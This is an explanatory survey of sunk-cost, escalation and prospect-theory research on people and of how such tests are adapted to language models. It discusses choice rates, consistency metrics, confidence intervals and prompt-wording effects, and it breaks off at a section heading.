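# Sunk-Cost and Prospect-Theory Effects in Language-Model Decisions

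## Sunk costs, prospect theory and the human experiments

A sunk cost is money, time or effort that has already been spent and can't be recovered. People are more likely to continue a project when someone mentions what has already been spent on it, even if that spending hasn't improved its prospects. Psychologists call this the sunk-cost effect. Prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, is a broader model of how people choose under risk. It covers, among other things, their willingness to gamble to avoid a loss. The evidence for both comes from decades of experiments on people. Large language models learned from text that people wrote, and they now give advice and make decisions of the same kind, so researchers have started testing them on problems from those experiments.

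One of those problems comes from *The Psychology of Sunk Cost* (Arkes and Blumer, 1985). An airline company has spent $9 million of a $10 million research budget on a plane that radar cannot detect. Another firm then starts selling one that is faster and cheaper to run. Should the company spend the last $1 million to finish its own plane? The other kind of problem is a choice between $450 for certain and a coin flip that pays $1,000 on heads and nothing on tails.

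An expected-value maximiser is a reference agent that always picks the option with the highest probability-weighted payoff. It flips the coin because 0.5 × $1,000 = $500, which is more than the certain $450. If the same sums are losses, it accepts the certain loss of $450, since the flip would cost $500 on average. For the plane, let R be the expected income from finishing it, C the remaining cost, S what the company could earn by stopping and K the money already spent. Finishing leaves the company with R − C − K and stopping leaves it with S − K. K cancels, so the agent finishes the plane only if R − C is larger than S. R is probably small because a better plane is already on sale.

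The two benchmarks are not equally binding. Preferring the certain $450 is not a mistake, because a person with rent due may reasonably give up $50 in expected value to avoid an even chance of getting nothing. Basing the company's decision on the sunk cost K is harder to defend, because K is the same whatever the company does.

There can still be good reasons for past spending to affect a decision. It can be evidence about what will happen next. Arkes and Blumer discuss a person waiting for a bus. The longer the wait so far, the sooner the bus is likely to come, so it may be sensible to keep waiting. Past spending can also affect reputation. Umphres (2020) found, in four experiments and a replication with 2,754 American adults, that observers rated decision makers who escalated after a prior investment as more competent, warm and confident than those who did not. Without a prior investment,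 the pattern reversed. A contract may also penalize quitting, though that penalty is a future cost and should be counted anyway. Finally, spending leaves the spender poorer, which can change how much risk they can bear. A clean test of the sunk-cost effect has to hold all these factors equal and vary only the mention of the earlier investment.

### Theatre tickets, ski trips and an unfinished plane

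Arkes and Blumer came closest to that standard at the ticket window of the Ohio University Theater. They randomly assigned the first 60 people who asked for a 1982–83 season ticket to pay the full price of $15, $2 less or $7 less. The seller explained the discounts as a promotion. The experimenters excluded six buyers who had come as couples, leaving 54, and used colour-coded stubs to track how many tickets each buyer used. Over the first five plays, the full-price group used an average of 4.11 tickets each, against 3.32 in the $2 group and 3.29 in the $7 group. Over the last five plays, the groups did not differ significantly (2.28, 1.84 and 2.18).

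The experiment measured real behaviour under random assignment, and a $2 discount over a whole season is too small to have changed how people could afford to spend their evenings. But the statistical evidence is weak. Arkes and Blumer used one-tailed tests, with t values of 1.79 and 1.83, and neither difference would reach the usual 5% level in a two-tailed test. In their overall analysis, only the half of the season had a significant effect on attendance. Oddly, the $7 discount lowered attendance no more than the $2 discount did, although it removed far more of the sunk cost.

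The effects in the questionnaires were much larger. Arkes and Blumer gave the plane problem to college students, and 41 of 48 (85%) chose to finish the plane. Other students read a version in which the company had spent nothing so far and an employee proposed using the last $1 million of research funds to build the plane, and 10 of 60 (17%) agreed. A $1 million plane might have seemed lower in quality than a $10 million one, so Arkes and Blumer raised the price in the no-investment version to $10 million, and again 10 of 60 agreed. When the story was about "Acme Airlines" instead of the reader's own company, the figures were 64% with the prior investment and 5% without it.

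Two features of this problem make its result harder to interpret. The more that has been spent, the closer the project is to completion, and people may simply like finishing things. The prior investment also changed what students believed about the plane. Those who read the sunk-cost version put its chance of financial success at 41% on average, compared with 34% for the others. Arkes and Blumer could not tell whether the higher estimate led to the decision to continue, resulted from it, or both.

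In Arkes and Blumer's ski-trip problem, students imagined having bought a $100 ticket for a weekend in Michigan and a $50 ticket for one in Wisconsin that they expected to enjoy more. They then learned that the trips fell on the same weekend and that neither ticket could be returned. Of 61 students, 33 (54%) chose Michigan. In a later version, the trips were free from a radio station, so the students had paid for neither, and 44 of 86 (51%) still chose Michigan. Arkes and Blumer treated this as weak evidence about whether personal involvement matters. It also seems possible that some students took the higher price as a sign of quality, since about half chose the $100 trip even when they had spent nothing. In that case, the original result is not purely about sunk cost.

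Another 181 students answered the same problem, to test whether economics teaching helps. It did not help, since roughly a third chose Michigan whether or not they had studied economics, including in a class that had covered sunk costs that semester. That share is about 20 percentage points below the first sample's on an identical question, so one sample's percentage is not a reliable figure for humans in general.

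### Staw's two-stage investment task

Escalation of commitment means putting more resources into a failing course of action after bad results. The organisational psychologist Barry Staw introduced the standard test of it in 1976. Business students play an executive at a company whose profits are falling. They read ten years of financial figures and give $10 million of research money to one of two divisions, Consumer Products or Industrial Products. Five years later in the story, a randomly assigned half of the participants learn that the division they chose has recovered while the other has declined, and the rest learn the reverse. They then split $20 million between the two divisions as they like. A low-responsibility group makes only this second decision, after reading that another executive made the first.

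*Escalation Bias* (Armstrong, Coviello and Safranek, 1993) reports that, among participants who had made the first choice themselves, those given bad news put 64.8% of the new money (about $13.0 million) back into their original division, and those given good news put in 46.0% (about $9.2 million). Staw found a weaker tendency to invest more after bad news among participants who had inherited the decision, and he took the difference as a sign that people invest further to justify their own earlier judgement.

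Schulz-Hardt, Thurow-Kröning and Frey offer a simpler explanation in *Preference-based escalation*. People who choose a division mostly prefer it and continue to prefer it, while some of the people who inherit a division would have picked the other one. The group that chose could therefore invest more even if no one in it felt a need to justify the earlier choice.

Armstrong and colleagues raise the more basic objection that Staw's participants never had enough information to work out which division would return more on the next dollar. Almost any split can therefore be defended. For example, a division in trouble might need the money most. The task can show that two groups decide differently, but not that either group decides wrongly.

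The result has also not held up well. Armstrong and colleagues obtained the original materials from Staw, changed research spending to advertising or product design, and ran seven comparisons with 365 participants, all of them responsible for the first choice. In five of the seven, people who got bad news reinvested less than people who got good news. The other two leaned towards escalation, but not significantly. The marketing context does not seem to explain this, because Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers, in *Economics and Business Review* (2021), kept Staw's own vignette, translated into Polish, and also found no escalation. Their participants (also 365, by coincidence) gave more to the successful division, regardless of who had made the first decision. However, the study omitted a step in which Staw's participants had to justify their first choice in writing, which may have strengthened their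 commitment.

FORRT's online atlas of replications lists this failure alongside a mixed result from 2022 in its entry for Staw's paper, *Knee-deep in the big muddy*. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), a preregistered study, found partial support for Staw. Together, these results suggest that escalation occurs in some settings, but its size in this particular task is uncertain. Comparisons between language models and "humans" on Staw's task often use a single sample of students from the 1970s as the human baseline.

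### Most of the data are answers to stories

Apart from the theatre experiment, nobody in these studies spent or lost anything. Howard, Sehl and colleagues (2024), in *Sunk cost predictions as theory of mind*, point out that researchers have mostly studied the sunk-cost bias by asking people to predict actions, usually their own. People answer such questions using their beliefs about how minds work. Howard and colleagues asked participants about a character called Pax, who has collected two identical-looking rocks, one easy to get and one hard, and can keep only one. Participants expected a human adult to favour the rock that was hard to get, but did not expect this of a baby or a chicken. So people hold a folk theory of the sunk-cost effect, and their answers to a vignette may reflect that theory as well as the effect itself.

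Experiments with real stakes give less consistent results. In *Evaluating the Sunk Cost Effect*, Ronayne, Sgroi and Tuckwell (2020) had participants work to earn a lottery, then offered to swap it for a plainly better one. About 23% kept the worse lottery. They estimate that about a third of that reflects the endowment effect, the tendency to overvalue what one already owns. Białek and colleagues cite an experiment by Negrini, Riedl and Wibral in which the same participants showed a sunk-cost effect in hypothetical scenarios and a reverse effect when they had to act. The evidence is weaker still for mental effort. Bogdanov and colleagues (2026) describe a series of direct replications that failed to reproduce an earlier sunk-effort effect.

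### Prospect theory and a worked gamble

Prospect theory replaces the expected-value sum with a sum of distorted values and distorted probabilities. Outcomes count as gains or losses from a reference point, usually the chooser's present position, and not as levels of total wealth. The value of an outcome x is

v(x) = x^σ for gains,
v(x) = −λ(−x)^σ for losses.

The exponent σ sets the curvature. Below 1, each further dollar counts for less, so the step from $900 to $1,000 feels smaller than the step from $0 to $100. The multiplier λ is loss aversion, meaning how many times more a loss weighs than an equal gain; at λ = 1 there is none. A weighting function turns the stated probability p into a decision weight:

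w(p) = p^γ / [p^γ + (1 − p)^γ]^(1/γ).

At γ = 1, the weight equals the probability. When γ is below 1, small probabilities count for too much and large ones for too little. With γ = 0.61, a 1% chance is weighted as about 5.5% and a 99% chance as about 91%. A gamble with a single prize x at probability p is worth w(p) × v(x).

In 1992, Tversky and Kahneman revised the theory as cumulative prospect theory and estimated typical human values of σ = 0.88, λ = 2.25, and γ = 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. With these values, the certain $450 in the coin-flip example is worth 450^0.88 ≈ 216. The $1,000 prize is worth 1,000^0.88 ≈ 437, and an even chance of winning it has a weight of 0.42, so the flip is worth about 184. For losses, the certain option is worth −2.25 × 216 ≈ −486. An even chance of losing has a weight of 0.454, so the flip is worth −2.25 × 437 × 0.454 ≈ −446.

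| | Certain option | Coin flip | Expected-value maximiser picks | Prospect theory picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain $450, or flip for $1,000 | 216 | 184 | the flip | the certain $450 |
| Lose $450, or flip to lose $1,000 | −486 | −446 | the certain loss | the flip |

Prospect theory disagrees with the benchmark in both rows. If the probability were left at an undistorted 0.5, the flip for gains would be worth 218, slightly better than the certain 216, and the flip for losses would be worth −491, slightly worse than the certain −486. The curvature nearly cancels the $50 difference in expected value, and underweighting the even chance then reverses the choice. Loss aversion has no effect here, since λ multiplies both losses equally, but it matters when a gamble mixes gains and losses. A coin flip to win $150 or lose $100 has an expected value of +$25, but with these parameters it is worth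 about −24, and the prize would have to reach roughly $274 before the flip became acceptable.

These numbers summarise the choices of particular groups of people, and individuals vary. Researchers have fitted the same parameters to language models, as described in "Fitting prospect theory to choices between gambles".

### Reflection and framing

The reflection effect is the switch from caution when choosing between gains to gambling when choosing between losses. In a well-known example from Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 paper, 80% of participants preferred a certain gain of 3,000 Israeli pounds to an 80% chance of gaining 4,000. When the same amounts were losses, 92% preferred an 80% chance of losing 4,000 to a certain loss of 3,000.

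A framing effect looks similar, but the outcomes stay the same and only their description changes. The classic case is the Asian disease problem, from Tversky and Kahneman's *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981). Participants read that the United States is preparing for an unusual disease that is expected to kill 600 people, and they chose between two programmes. One group of 152 read that under programme A, 200 people will be saved, while under B there is a one-third chance that all 600 will be saved and a two-thirds chance that nobody will. In this group, 72% chose the certain option, A. Another group of 155 read that under programme C, 400 people will die, while under D there is a one-third chance that nobody will die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 will. In this group, only 22% chose the certain option, C.

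If readers take "200 will be saved" to mean exactly 200, A and C are the same programme, and so are B and D. Prospect theory explains the reversal by a change in reference point. The wording "saved" encourages readers to start from 600 deaths and count gains, while "die" encourages them to start from no deaths and count losses.

People who are cautious with gains and bold with losses may still have stable preferences, because gains and losses are different outcomes. A test can show that someone's preferences are inconsistent if they switch programmes only because "saved" was changed to "die", since the outcomes are the same under both wordings.

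### Why a past loss might encourage a gamble

Sunk costs enter prospect theory through the reference point. Arkes and Blumer, following the economist Richard Thaler, suppose that someone who has made a bad investment keeps measuring outcomes from where they stood before it, instead of writing it off. That puts them some way down the loss side of the curve, where a further loss hurts little and an equal gain brings more relief. An even bet of $100 is unattractive to someone at the reference point, because the loss counts 2.25 times as much as the gain. Someone already $1,000 down would end up either $900 or $1,100 down. Both outcomes are losses, so the 2.25 multiplier (λ) applies to both, and the curvature makes the bet slightly attractive.

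Arkes and Blumer adapt an example from Thaler in which two friends have tickets to a football game in a snowstorm. One ticket was free and the other cost $12. Suppose that the misery of the storm is equivalent to losing $20 and that the pleasure of the game exactly offsets it, so the friend with the free ticket is indifferent about going. With σ = 0.88 and λ = 2.25, a $20 loss has a value of −31.4, so the game is worth +31.4. If the friend who paid stays home, the $12 loss has a value of −20.0. If that friend goes, the storm and the ticket merge into one loss of $32, worth −47.5, and adding the game gives −16.1, which is better than staying home. Because of the curvature of the value function, the storm reduces value less when added to an existing loss than it would alone, whatever the price of the ticket.

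Arkes and Blumer add the certainty effect, the extra weight people give to certain outcomes. Abandoning the radar-blank plane project makes the loss certain, while finishing it leaves some chance, however small, of avoiding the loss.

A weak point in this account is that prospect theory does not specify where the reference point lies. If the friend who paid has forgotten the $12 by the day of the game, the theory predicts no sunk-cost effect. *Why choose wisely if you have already paid?* (Jessup, Assaad and Wick, 2018) puts the reference point somewhere else again. Participants bet on a wheel with one colour covering 40% of the area and two covering 30% each. All colours paid the same, so the largest was always the right choice. In the first study, people who played free picked it 82% of the time, compared with 64% for people who paid a fee on every spin. The groups were small and uneven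 (9 and 31 people), but a second study with 77 people, which held expected winnings equal, also found more bad picks among those who paid.

Jessup and colleagues suggest that paying moves the reference point up to the winning outcome, so that anything less feels like a loss. The options are then closer in value, and people distinguish them less reliably. On this account, a sunk cost makes choices worse without necessarily making people persist.

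Prospect theory also doesn't explain why a sure loss should be so unpleasant. Arkes and Blumer argue that people hate to appear wasteful. They asked students to imagine two identical TV dinners, one bought for $3 and one for $5. Both are hot, but a guest has cancelled, so one must be thrown away. Most of the 89 students had no preference, but 21 would eat the $5 dinner and only 2 the $3 one. Those who chose the $5 dinner felt it was worse to throw away the more expensive one, even though the choice involved no risk for a value curve to act on and no failing project to rescue.

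### What counts as a choice by a language model

A person in these experiments ticks one box, once. A language model produces text in small pieces called tokens, each a word or part of a word, and at every step it computes a score for each possible next token. The software converts the scores into probabilities and draws one token at random. If the scores are z₁, z₂ and so on, the probability of token i is

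P(i) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T).

T is the temperature, a setting that the user or the provider controls. Suppose a model must answer "A" or "B" and the score for A is higher by 1. At T = 1 it answers A 73% of the time, at T = 0.5 about 88%, and at T = 2 about 62%. As T approaches 0, it gives the higher-scoring answer almost every time. One answer therefore reveals little about how likely the model was to give it. A model that picks the certain $450 may have had a nearly 100% chance of doing so, or a chance close to 50%.

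Researchers deal with this by running the same prompt many times and reporting a choice rate, the share of runs in which the model picks a given option. For example, in *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025) ran 500 trials per condition when they gave Staw's task to an OpenAI model (see "Investment decisions with responsibility, colleagues and personal stakes").

A model's choice rate and a human percentage measure different things, even when the numbers match. The 72% in the Asian disease problem is a share of 152 people who answered once each, and each of them might have given the same answer again the next day. A rate of 72% from a model is how often one system gives an answer when it is asked the same question repeatedly, and it depends on the temperature, which has no obvious counterpart in the human experiment.

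The kind of model also matters. A conversational model usually answers without reasoning at length first, so its choice may depend on the scores for a single token near the start of the reply. A reasoning model is trained to work through a problem at length before it answers. Given the coin flip, it may first write that half of $1,000 is $500, and it then computes the scores for the final "A" or "B" from text that includes this arithmetic. Chance still plays a role, but earlier in the response, since two runs can diverge because one began by calculating and the other by discussing risk.

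## How variation in a model's answers is measured

A model may take the certain $450 in one run and the coin flip in the next. If the two prompts were identical, the difference is random variation from how the software samples tokens. A model with a 70% chance of picking the certain option will pick it in seven runs out of ten on average, but it could easily pick it five or nine times in a particular set of ten.

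If the prompts differed, the model may have responded to relevant information. For example, raising the prize from $1,000 to $1,500 is a good reason to switch to the flip. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, Bose (2026) showed gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, a number before asking it to estimate a quantity. Such a number, called an anchor, pulls people's estimates towards itself. The model ignored the anchor on general-knowledge questions, but gave an answer close to it when Bose had invented the quantity. Bose points out that the anchor was the only information the model had about the invented quantity, so using it was arguably rational, even though the result can look like an extreme bias.

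The model may also have responded to an irrelevant detail, such as a label. *Prompt architecture induces methodological artifacts in large language models* reports that GPT can judge the set arbitrarily labelled "Set B" to be closer to "Set A" in at least 80% of cases, just because of how the prompt is built.

Repeating a prompt shows how much of a change in a model's answers is random. Researchers have to judge case by case whether the contents of the prompts justified the rest of the change.

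### Twenty models, 360 people and three pairs of gambles

In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) gave the same risky choices to 20 language models and 360 people in the United States. Seven of the models were proprietary or widely used systems, including GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5. Seven were smaller open-weight models, and six were intermediate training stages of Olmo 3, an open model family.

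All the questions came from three pairs of gambles. Each pair had a gain version and a loss version.

| Pair | Option A | Option B | Expected values | Maximiser picks, gains | Maximiser picks, losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 with probability 0.33 | 96 with probability 0.34 | 33 and 32.64 | A | B |
| 2 | 5,000 with probability 0.80 | 3,500 for certain | 4,000 and 3,500 | A | B |
| 3 | 7 with probability 0.10 | 4 with probability 0.20 | 0.70 and 0.80 | B | A |

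Ge and colleagues used 6 questions that stated the amounts and probabilities and 48 that showed 20 or 100 past payoffs from each option and left the model to infer the odds. They asked each question with the options in both orders and with three different instructions about explaining the answer, which makes 54 × 2 × 3 = 324 prompts per model. They ran each prompt 10 times at temperature 1, discarded answers without a valid choice, and computed choice rates from the rest.

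It can be hard to tell which changes in a model's answers are warranted. In pair 1, the options' expected values differ by only 0.36, but the average of 20 random payoffs from either option typically differs from that option's expected value by about 10. Option B therefore pays more in close to half of such histories, and a model that switches to B after reading one of those is using the evidence it has.

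### Decisiveness and consistency

For each context x (one pair, presented in one particular way), let p(x) be the share of valid runs in which the model picks a chosen reference gamble. Let X be the set of all contexts and |X| their number. Ge and colleagues define

decisiveness = (1/|X|) Σ max{p(x), 1 − p(x)}.

The score for a question is the share of runs in which the model gives its more frequent answer. A model that picks one gamble in 8 of 10 runs scores 0.8, whichever gamble it is. A model that always gives the same answer scores 1, and one that answers at random scores 0.5. The score comes directly from choice rates, while the parameter β, also called decisiveness, comes from fitting a choice model and describes how strongly a difference in value affects the choice. A model with a high β would still split evenly between two gambles that it valued equally, and so would score 0.5 on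 that question.

Decisiveness is no sign of good judgement, because a model that always answers "A" without reading the options scores 1. Order consistency can expose that model. Let S(x) be the set of variants of a context that should all receive the same answer, in this case the two orders of the options. Then

order consistency = 1 − (1/|X|) Σ [max p(x′) − min p(x′)],

where the maximum and minimum are over the variants x′ in S(x). The rate p follows the gamble and not the letter. If a model always answers "A", its rate for the reference gamble is 1 when that gamble comes first and 0 when it comes second, so its order consistency is 0. A model that picks whichever option comes first 78% of the time has rates of 0.78 and 0.22, and scores 0.44.

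*CogBias* (2026) found that, across three models, between 30% and 66% of choices in one group of tests depended on the order of the options. In another group, the models picked the first option 77–79% of the time. Averaging over both orders removes this bias from the average, but it also makes a model that always answers "A" look the same as one that chooses at random, since both appear to choose each gamble half the time.

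Prompt consistency uses the same formula, with S(x) as the three instructions: answer with a letter only, add one brief sentence of explanation, or add a brief mathematical explanation. A change in answer is less clearly unwarranted here, because writing out the arithmetic before giving a letter can improve the model's choice. Ge and colleagues did not separate explanations written before the choice from those written after it, and they did not test all the instructions on people. A low score therefore means that the instruction affected the model's answers, which may not be a mistake.

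Random variation also affects all these scores. A model that ignores order and picks each gamble with a probability of exactly 0.5 should have a decisiveness of 0.5 and an order consistency of 1. With 10 runs per question, chance alone raises its average decisiveness to about 0.62. Its choice rates in the two orders also differ by about 0.18 on average, which lowers its order consistency to about 0.82. The problem is smaller for models that nearly always give the same answer, as most of those in the study did. Ge and colleagues also report that raising the number of runs to 50 changed little.

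### Two framing scores that can disagree

Ge and colleagues define the last of their measures as

frame consistency = 1 − (1/|X|) Σ |p(gain) − (1 − p(loss))|.

Bose measures framing with a different score, P(safe | gain) − P(safe | loss), which is the amount by which the rate of choosing the safe option falls when gains become losses. The two scores can give opposite impressions of the same behaviour. The table gives both scores for pair 2, where the safe option is the certain 3,500, and for the participants in Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 problem.

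| Chooser | Safe option, gains | Safe option, losses | Framing score | Frame consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always takes the safe option | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Expected-value maximiser | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Complete reflection effect | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Chooses at random | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Participants in 1979 | 0.80 | 0.08 | 0.72 | 0.88 |

Bose's framing score is g − l, where g and l are the rates of choosing the safe option when outcomes are framed as gains and as losses. Frame consistency is 1 − |g + l − 1|, so it depends only on the sum of the two rates, not their difference. A model that always chooses the safe option therefore shows no framing effect but has the worst possible frame consistency. A person who always chooses the safe option for gains and always gambles on losses has the largest possible framing effect and perfect frame consistency.

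The appropriate score depends on what the loss version changes. If it describes the same outcomes in different words, as in the Asian disease problem, a consistent chooser should keep the same option, so g should equal l. The frame-consistency formula would give Tversky and Kahneman's participants 0.94 on that problem (from rates of 72% and 22%), although their answers are a standard example of inconsistency. If the loss version turns gains into losses, an expected-value maximiser should switch options, and its frame-consistency score is higher when it does.

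The appendix to the paper shows that this is a test of reflection, although the paper calls it framing. Ge and colleagues kept the amounts and probabilities and put the word "Lose" in front, so an 80% chance of winning 5,000 became an 80% chance of losing 5,000. The outcomes themselves change sign, and the maximiser switches options in all three pairs.

That changes the meaning of one of the paper's more surprising findings, that gain and loss framing influences people much less than it influences conversational models. The score shows that the human choice rates for losses came closer to a mirror image of those for gains than the models' did. Either a strong reflection effect or near-random answers to the loss questions would produce that result.

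There is some evidence that people answered almost at random when facing losses. When Ge and colleagues fitted a choice model to the human answers on stated gambles, β for losses was 0.01, the lowest value they allowed, which means an almost even split between the options. The estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% interval reaching up to 189. But if the rate for losses is near 0.5, frame consistency cannot fall below 0.5 whatever people do with gains, while a model that always chooses the safe option in both versions scores 0. The finding therefore does not show that people are less affected by a change of wording than conversational models are. Testing that requires describing identical outcomes in two ways (see "Gain and loss wording in stated problems").

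### Paired contrasts and matched controls

Most tests of bias use a paired contrast. Researchers write two versions of a problem that differ in one feature, run each many times, and subtract one choice rate from the other. They then average the differences over many problems. Suppose mentioning a past investment raises the rate of continuing from 90% to 95% in one problem and from 20% to 25% in another. The overall rates are very different, but the paired difference is 5 percentage points in both problems.

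Pairing does not remove the effects of other things that change along with the feature being tested. A sentence about $9 million of past spending also makes the prompt longer and may suggest that the project is serious, as it may have done for Arkes and Blumer's students. A matched control, equal in length and structure but without the feature, removes the difference in length. The spending may still suggest something about the project's prospects, so both versions also have to state the same prospects.

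*Conditional Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2026) gives an example of how much a control can matter. The experiment measured how strongly eight models showed various cognitive biases, first on their own and then after an extra message in which the user displayed a bias. Let m be the measured strength of the bias with no extra message, with a neutral one, or with a biased one. Then

m(biased) − m(none) = [m(neutral) − m(none)] + [m(biased) − m(neutral)].

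The first bracket is the effect of having another message present, and the second is the effect of its content. In six of the eight models the total effect was positive, between 0.022 and 0.051, compared with average strengths of 0.342 to 0.437 without the message. For most biases, the presence of a message raised the measured bias by more than its content lowered it, so the positive totals are not evidence that models pick up biases from users. For GPT-4o the two effects cancelled, so the total was about zero even though both changed the model's answers. Claude 3.5 Haiku had a total of −0.064, mainly because a message of any kind reduced its bias.

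The same issue arises for agents with many earlier steps in their context, where a neutral history is the control (see "Agents that keep working on a failing path").

### Small differences and rates near zero

Some of the differences researchers look for are small. In *CogBias*, the shifts on tests of judgement ranged from 2.7 to 7.7 percentage points. When the choice rates for two versions of a prompt are both near 50% and the runs are independent, the 95% margin of error on their difference is about 1.96 × √(0.5/n), where n is the number of runs per version. With 10 runs per version the margin is 44 points, and reducing it to 5 takes about 770. An experiment with few runs per prompt can still detect a small effect by averaging over many prompts, but it gives little information about any one of them.

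Rates near zero need a different formula. The usual interval for a proportion is p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), which has zero width at p = 0. Taken literally, ten runs without a single risky choice would prove that the model never makes one. The Wilson interval avoids this. When an answer appears in none of n runs, its 95% upper bound is

z² / (n + z²), with z = 1.96.

When a response never appears, the upper bound on its true rate is 28% for 10 runs, 3.1% for 120 runs and 2.3% for 160 runs. Bose reports the last two figures for experiments in which many of the observed rates were zero. Zero out of 160 is good evidence that a response to that prompt is rare, but a response that never appears in 10 runs could still occur more than a quarter of the time.

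A narrow interval around zero can mislead when the prompt makes it obvious that a project should stop. A model may then stop the project every time, with or without a past investment. The difference in stopping rates is zero, but the prompt could not have revealed a weak sunk-cost effect that appears only when the decision is close.

### Repeated runs are not a population

The interval formulas also assume independent observations. If 160 people each answer once, one person's answer tells us nothing about the next person's beyond what the overall rate already does. Model runs usually come in clusters, because researchers run each of a few problems many times, and runs of the same problem tend to agree. A standard correction for clusters of equal size is

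n_eff = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ],

where m is the number of runs per problem and ρ is the correlation between runs of the same problem. Take 160 runs made up of 20 runs on each of 8 problems. If ρ is 0.5, they carry about as much information about problems of that kind as 15 independent observations. If ρ is 1, they are worth 8, one for each problem.

Bose released 41,904 trials but warns against treating them as that many independent samples. The framing experiment used one fixed scenario for each type of content, so the roughly 160 runs per condition give a precise rate for that scenario but are a sample of one for framing problems in general.

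Bose also describes an experiment that failed because it used repeated runs of one model as a population. It tested the false consensus effect, in which people overestimate how many others share their preferences. Bose asked the model to state a preference and guess what percentage of others would agree, then compared the guess with the actual share among the runs. The runs agreed with one another far more than people do, but the model's guesses stayed close to a modest majority. The guesses were therefore 3.8 to 18.5 points too low, the reverse of the human effect, which Bose treats as an artefact of the design.

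Pooled human answers can vary because people differ from one another, so it is a mistake to read their spread as one person's indecision. Ge and colleagues pool the answers of their 360 participants into a single distribution and find that people are less decisive than the models. But if half the participants would always choose A and the other half would always choose B, the pool would score 0.5 on decisiveness even though no participant is unsure.

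Testing many models instead of running one model many times helps only partly. Ge and colleagues found that the leading models fell into two groups, and that the choice rates of models in the same group had correlations above 0.8. Six of their 20 models were also training stages of the same family. Twenty such models provide much less independent evidence than 20 unrelated people.

### Why one wording cannot establish a bias

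Running a prompt more times reduces random variation in the answers, but not the variation caused by the prompt's wording. Pagliaro (2026), in *Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models*, tried to measure both. The study was built around a Bias Strength Index and used paired control and treatment prompts to test eight models for eleven biases. According to Bose's summary, Pagliaro split the uncertainty in each result into a statistical part and a systematic part that comes from the prompt's wording. The systematic part was larger for most of the biases.

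Many effects of a noticeable size therefore failed Pagliaro's conservative test, which worked at the level of prompt variants, but were significant in a second analysis at the level of individual trials. The first test has less power because there are far fewer wordings than trials. An effect that failed it varied too much between wordings for the study to be confident that it would appear in a new one, which doesn't show that the bias is absent.

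A simple calculation shows why this matters for the design of experiments. Suppose that the true effect of mentioning a past investment varies between wordings with a standard deviation of τ. Researchers try K wordings and run both versions of each n times. With choice rates near 50%, the standard error of the average effect is

√(τ²/K + 0.5/(K × n)).

Suppose, for illustration, that τ is 10 percentage points. One wording with 1,000 runs per version gives a standard error of 10.2 points, nearly all of it due to variation between wordings, and no number of additional runs can bring it below 10. Ten wordings with 100 runs per version use the same 2,000 runs and reduce it to 3.9. An effect of 8 points observed with one wording would therefore be a precise estimate for that prompt but weak evidence of a sunk-cost effect in the model. A result of zero would likewise be weak evidence that the model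 has no such effect, because another wording might produce one.

*Prompt architecture induces methodological artifacts in large language models* argues that there is no single neutral wording that everyone could use, and that a prompt that removes a bias from one task may fail on another. *The Bias is in the Details* (2025) similarly found that adding detail to a prompt increased models' resistance to the availability bias (judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind) by up to 14.9%, but reduced their resistance to another bias by up to 8.8%. In *CogBias*, prompts meant to reduce bias made answers much less dependent on position but slightly lowered accuracy on the judgement tests.

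Which wordings a study tests matters as well as how many. Ge and colleagues repeated part of their experiment on eight of the models with three openings, "You will be provided with", "Here are" and "Please consider", and the gap between their two groups remained. They also checked the gap by generating 1,000 synthetic datasets from the observed choice rates, which addresses random variation between runs. Neither check changes the gambles or puts them into a story. They acknowledge that a fuller study would need a broader set of decision problems than their three pairs.

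## Sunk-cost questions put in a single prompt

The simplest sunk-cost test for a language model is a paired contrast. The model reads a short story about a project, with or without a sentence about a prior investment, and decides whether to continue. Then

sunk-cost effect = P(continue | prior investment) − P(continue | no prior investment).

The students who answered Arkes and Blumer's plane problem showed an effect of 0.68. A model scores 0 if past spending doesn't affect its choices, whether it always continues, always stops or picks at random.

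Published results for models conflict. Much of the conflict seems to come from differences in what researchers changed between the two versions of the question and in what they told the model about the project's future.

### Twelve versions of one test

Bose's benchmark, PsyAgentBench, consists of classic psychology experiments rewritten for language models. Its design addresses a problem that is much less serious with human participants. The model's training data probably includes descriptions of the original experiment and its result, so a model that continues a failing project may be responding to the money already spent, or it may be reproducing the human behavior described in that data.

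Bose therefore varied three things besides the investment sentence. A named prompt tells the model which psychology experiment it is taking part in, while a blind prompt presents the same task as routine work. The content is either the textbook story or a story about invented projects with the same structure, which the model is less likely to have seen. The model gets either no persona or a one-sentence description of one. The high-agreeableness persona is "warm, cooperative, and values group harmony highly", and the low-agreeableness one is sceptical, independent-minded and comfortable disagreeing.

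These options combine into 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 cells. Bose ran the sunk-cost test only on gpt-oss-120B, at a temperature of 0.7, with 160 answers per cell. The sunk-cost effects were:

| Content | Prompt | No persona | High agreeableness | Low agreeableness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook | Blind | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Textbook | Named | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.006 |
| Invented | Blind | 0.000 | 0.000 | −0.013 |
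| Invented | Named | 0.000 | 0.000 | −0.019 |

Nine cells are exactly zero. The other three reflect differences of one, two and three answers in 160, and the two larger differences run against the human effect. Before collecting the data, Bose chose about 0.35 as the size of the human effect, based on Arkes and Blumer's paper and a 2012 meta-analysis of escalation research. That figure does not come from testing people on these stories, so it is only a rough guide to how they would answer.

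The named prompts did change this model's behaviour in other experiments. In Asch's conformity experiment, several actors give an obviously wrong answer about the length of a line before the participant answers. gpt-oss-120B never followed the actors with a blind prompt, but followed them 83.3% of the time when Bose named the experiment. Naming also produced a framing effect (see "Explanations for human-like and erratic answers"). So naming a famous experiment sometimes led the model to reproduce its result, but this did not happen for sunk costs. One possible reason is that most writing about sunk costs advises readers to ignore them, so the name would work as a warning, though Bose did not test this.

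### What a rate of zero can hide

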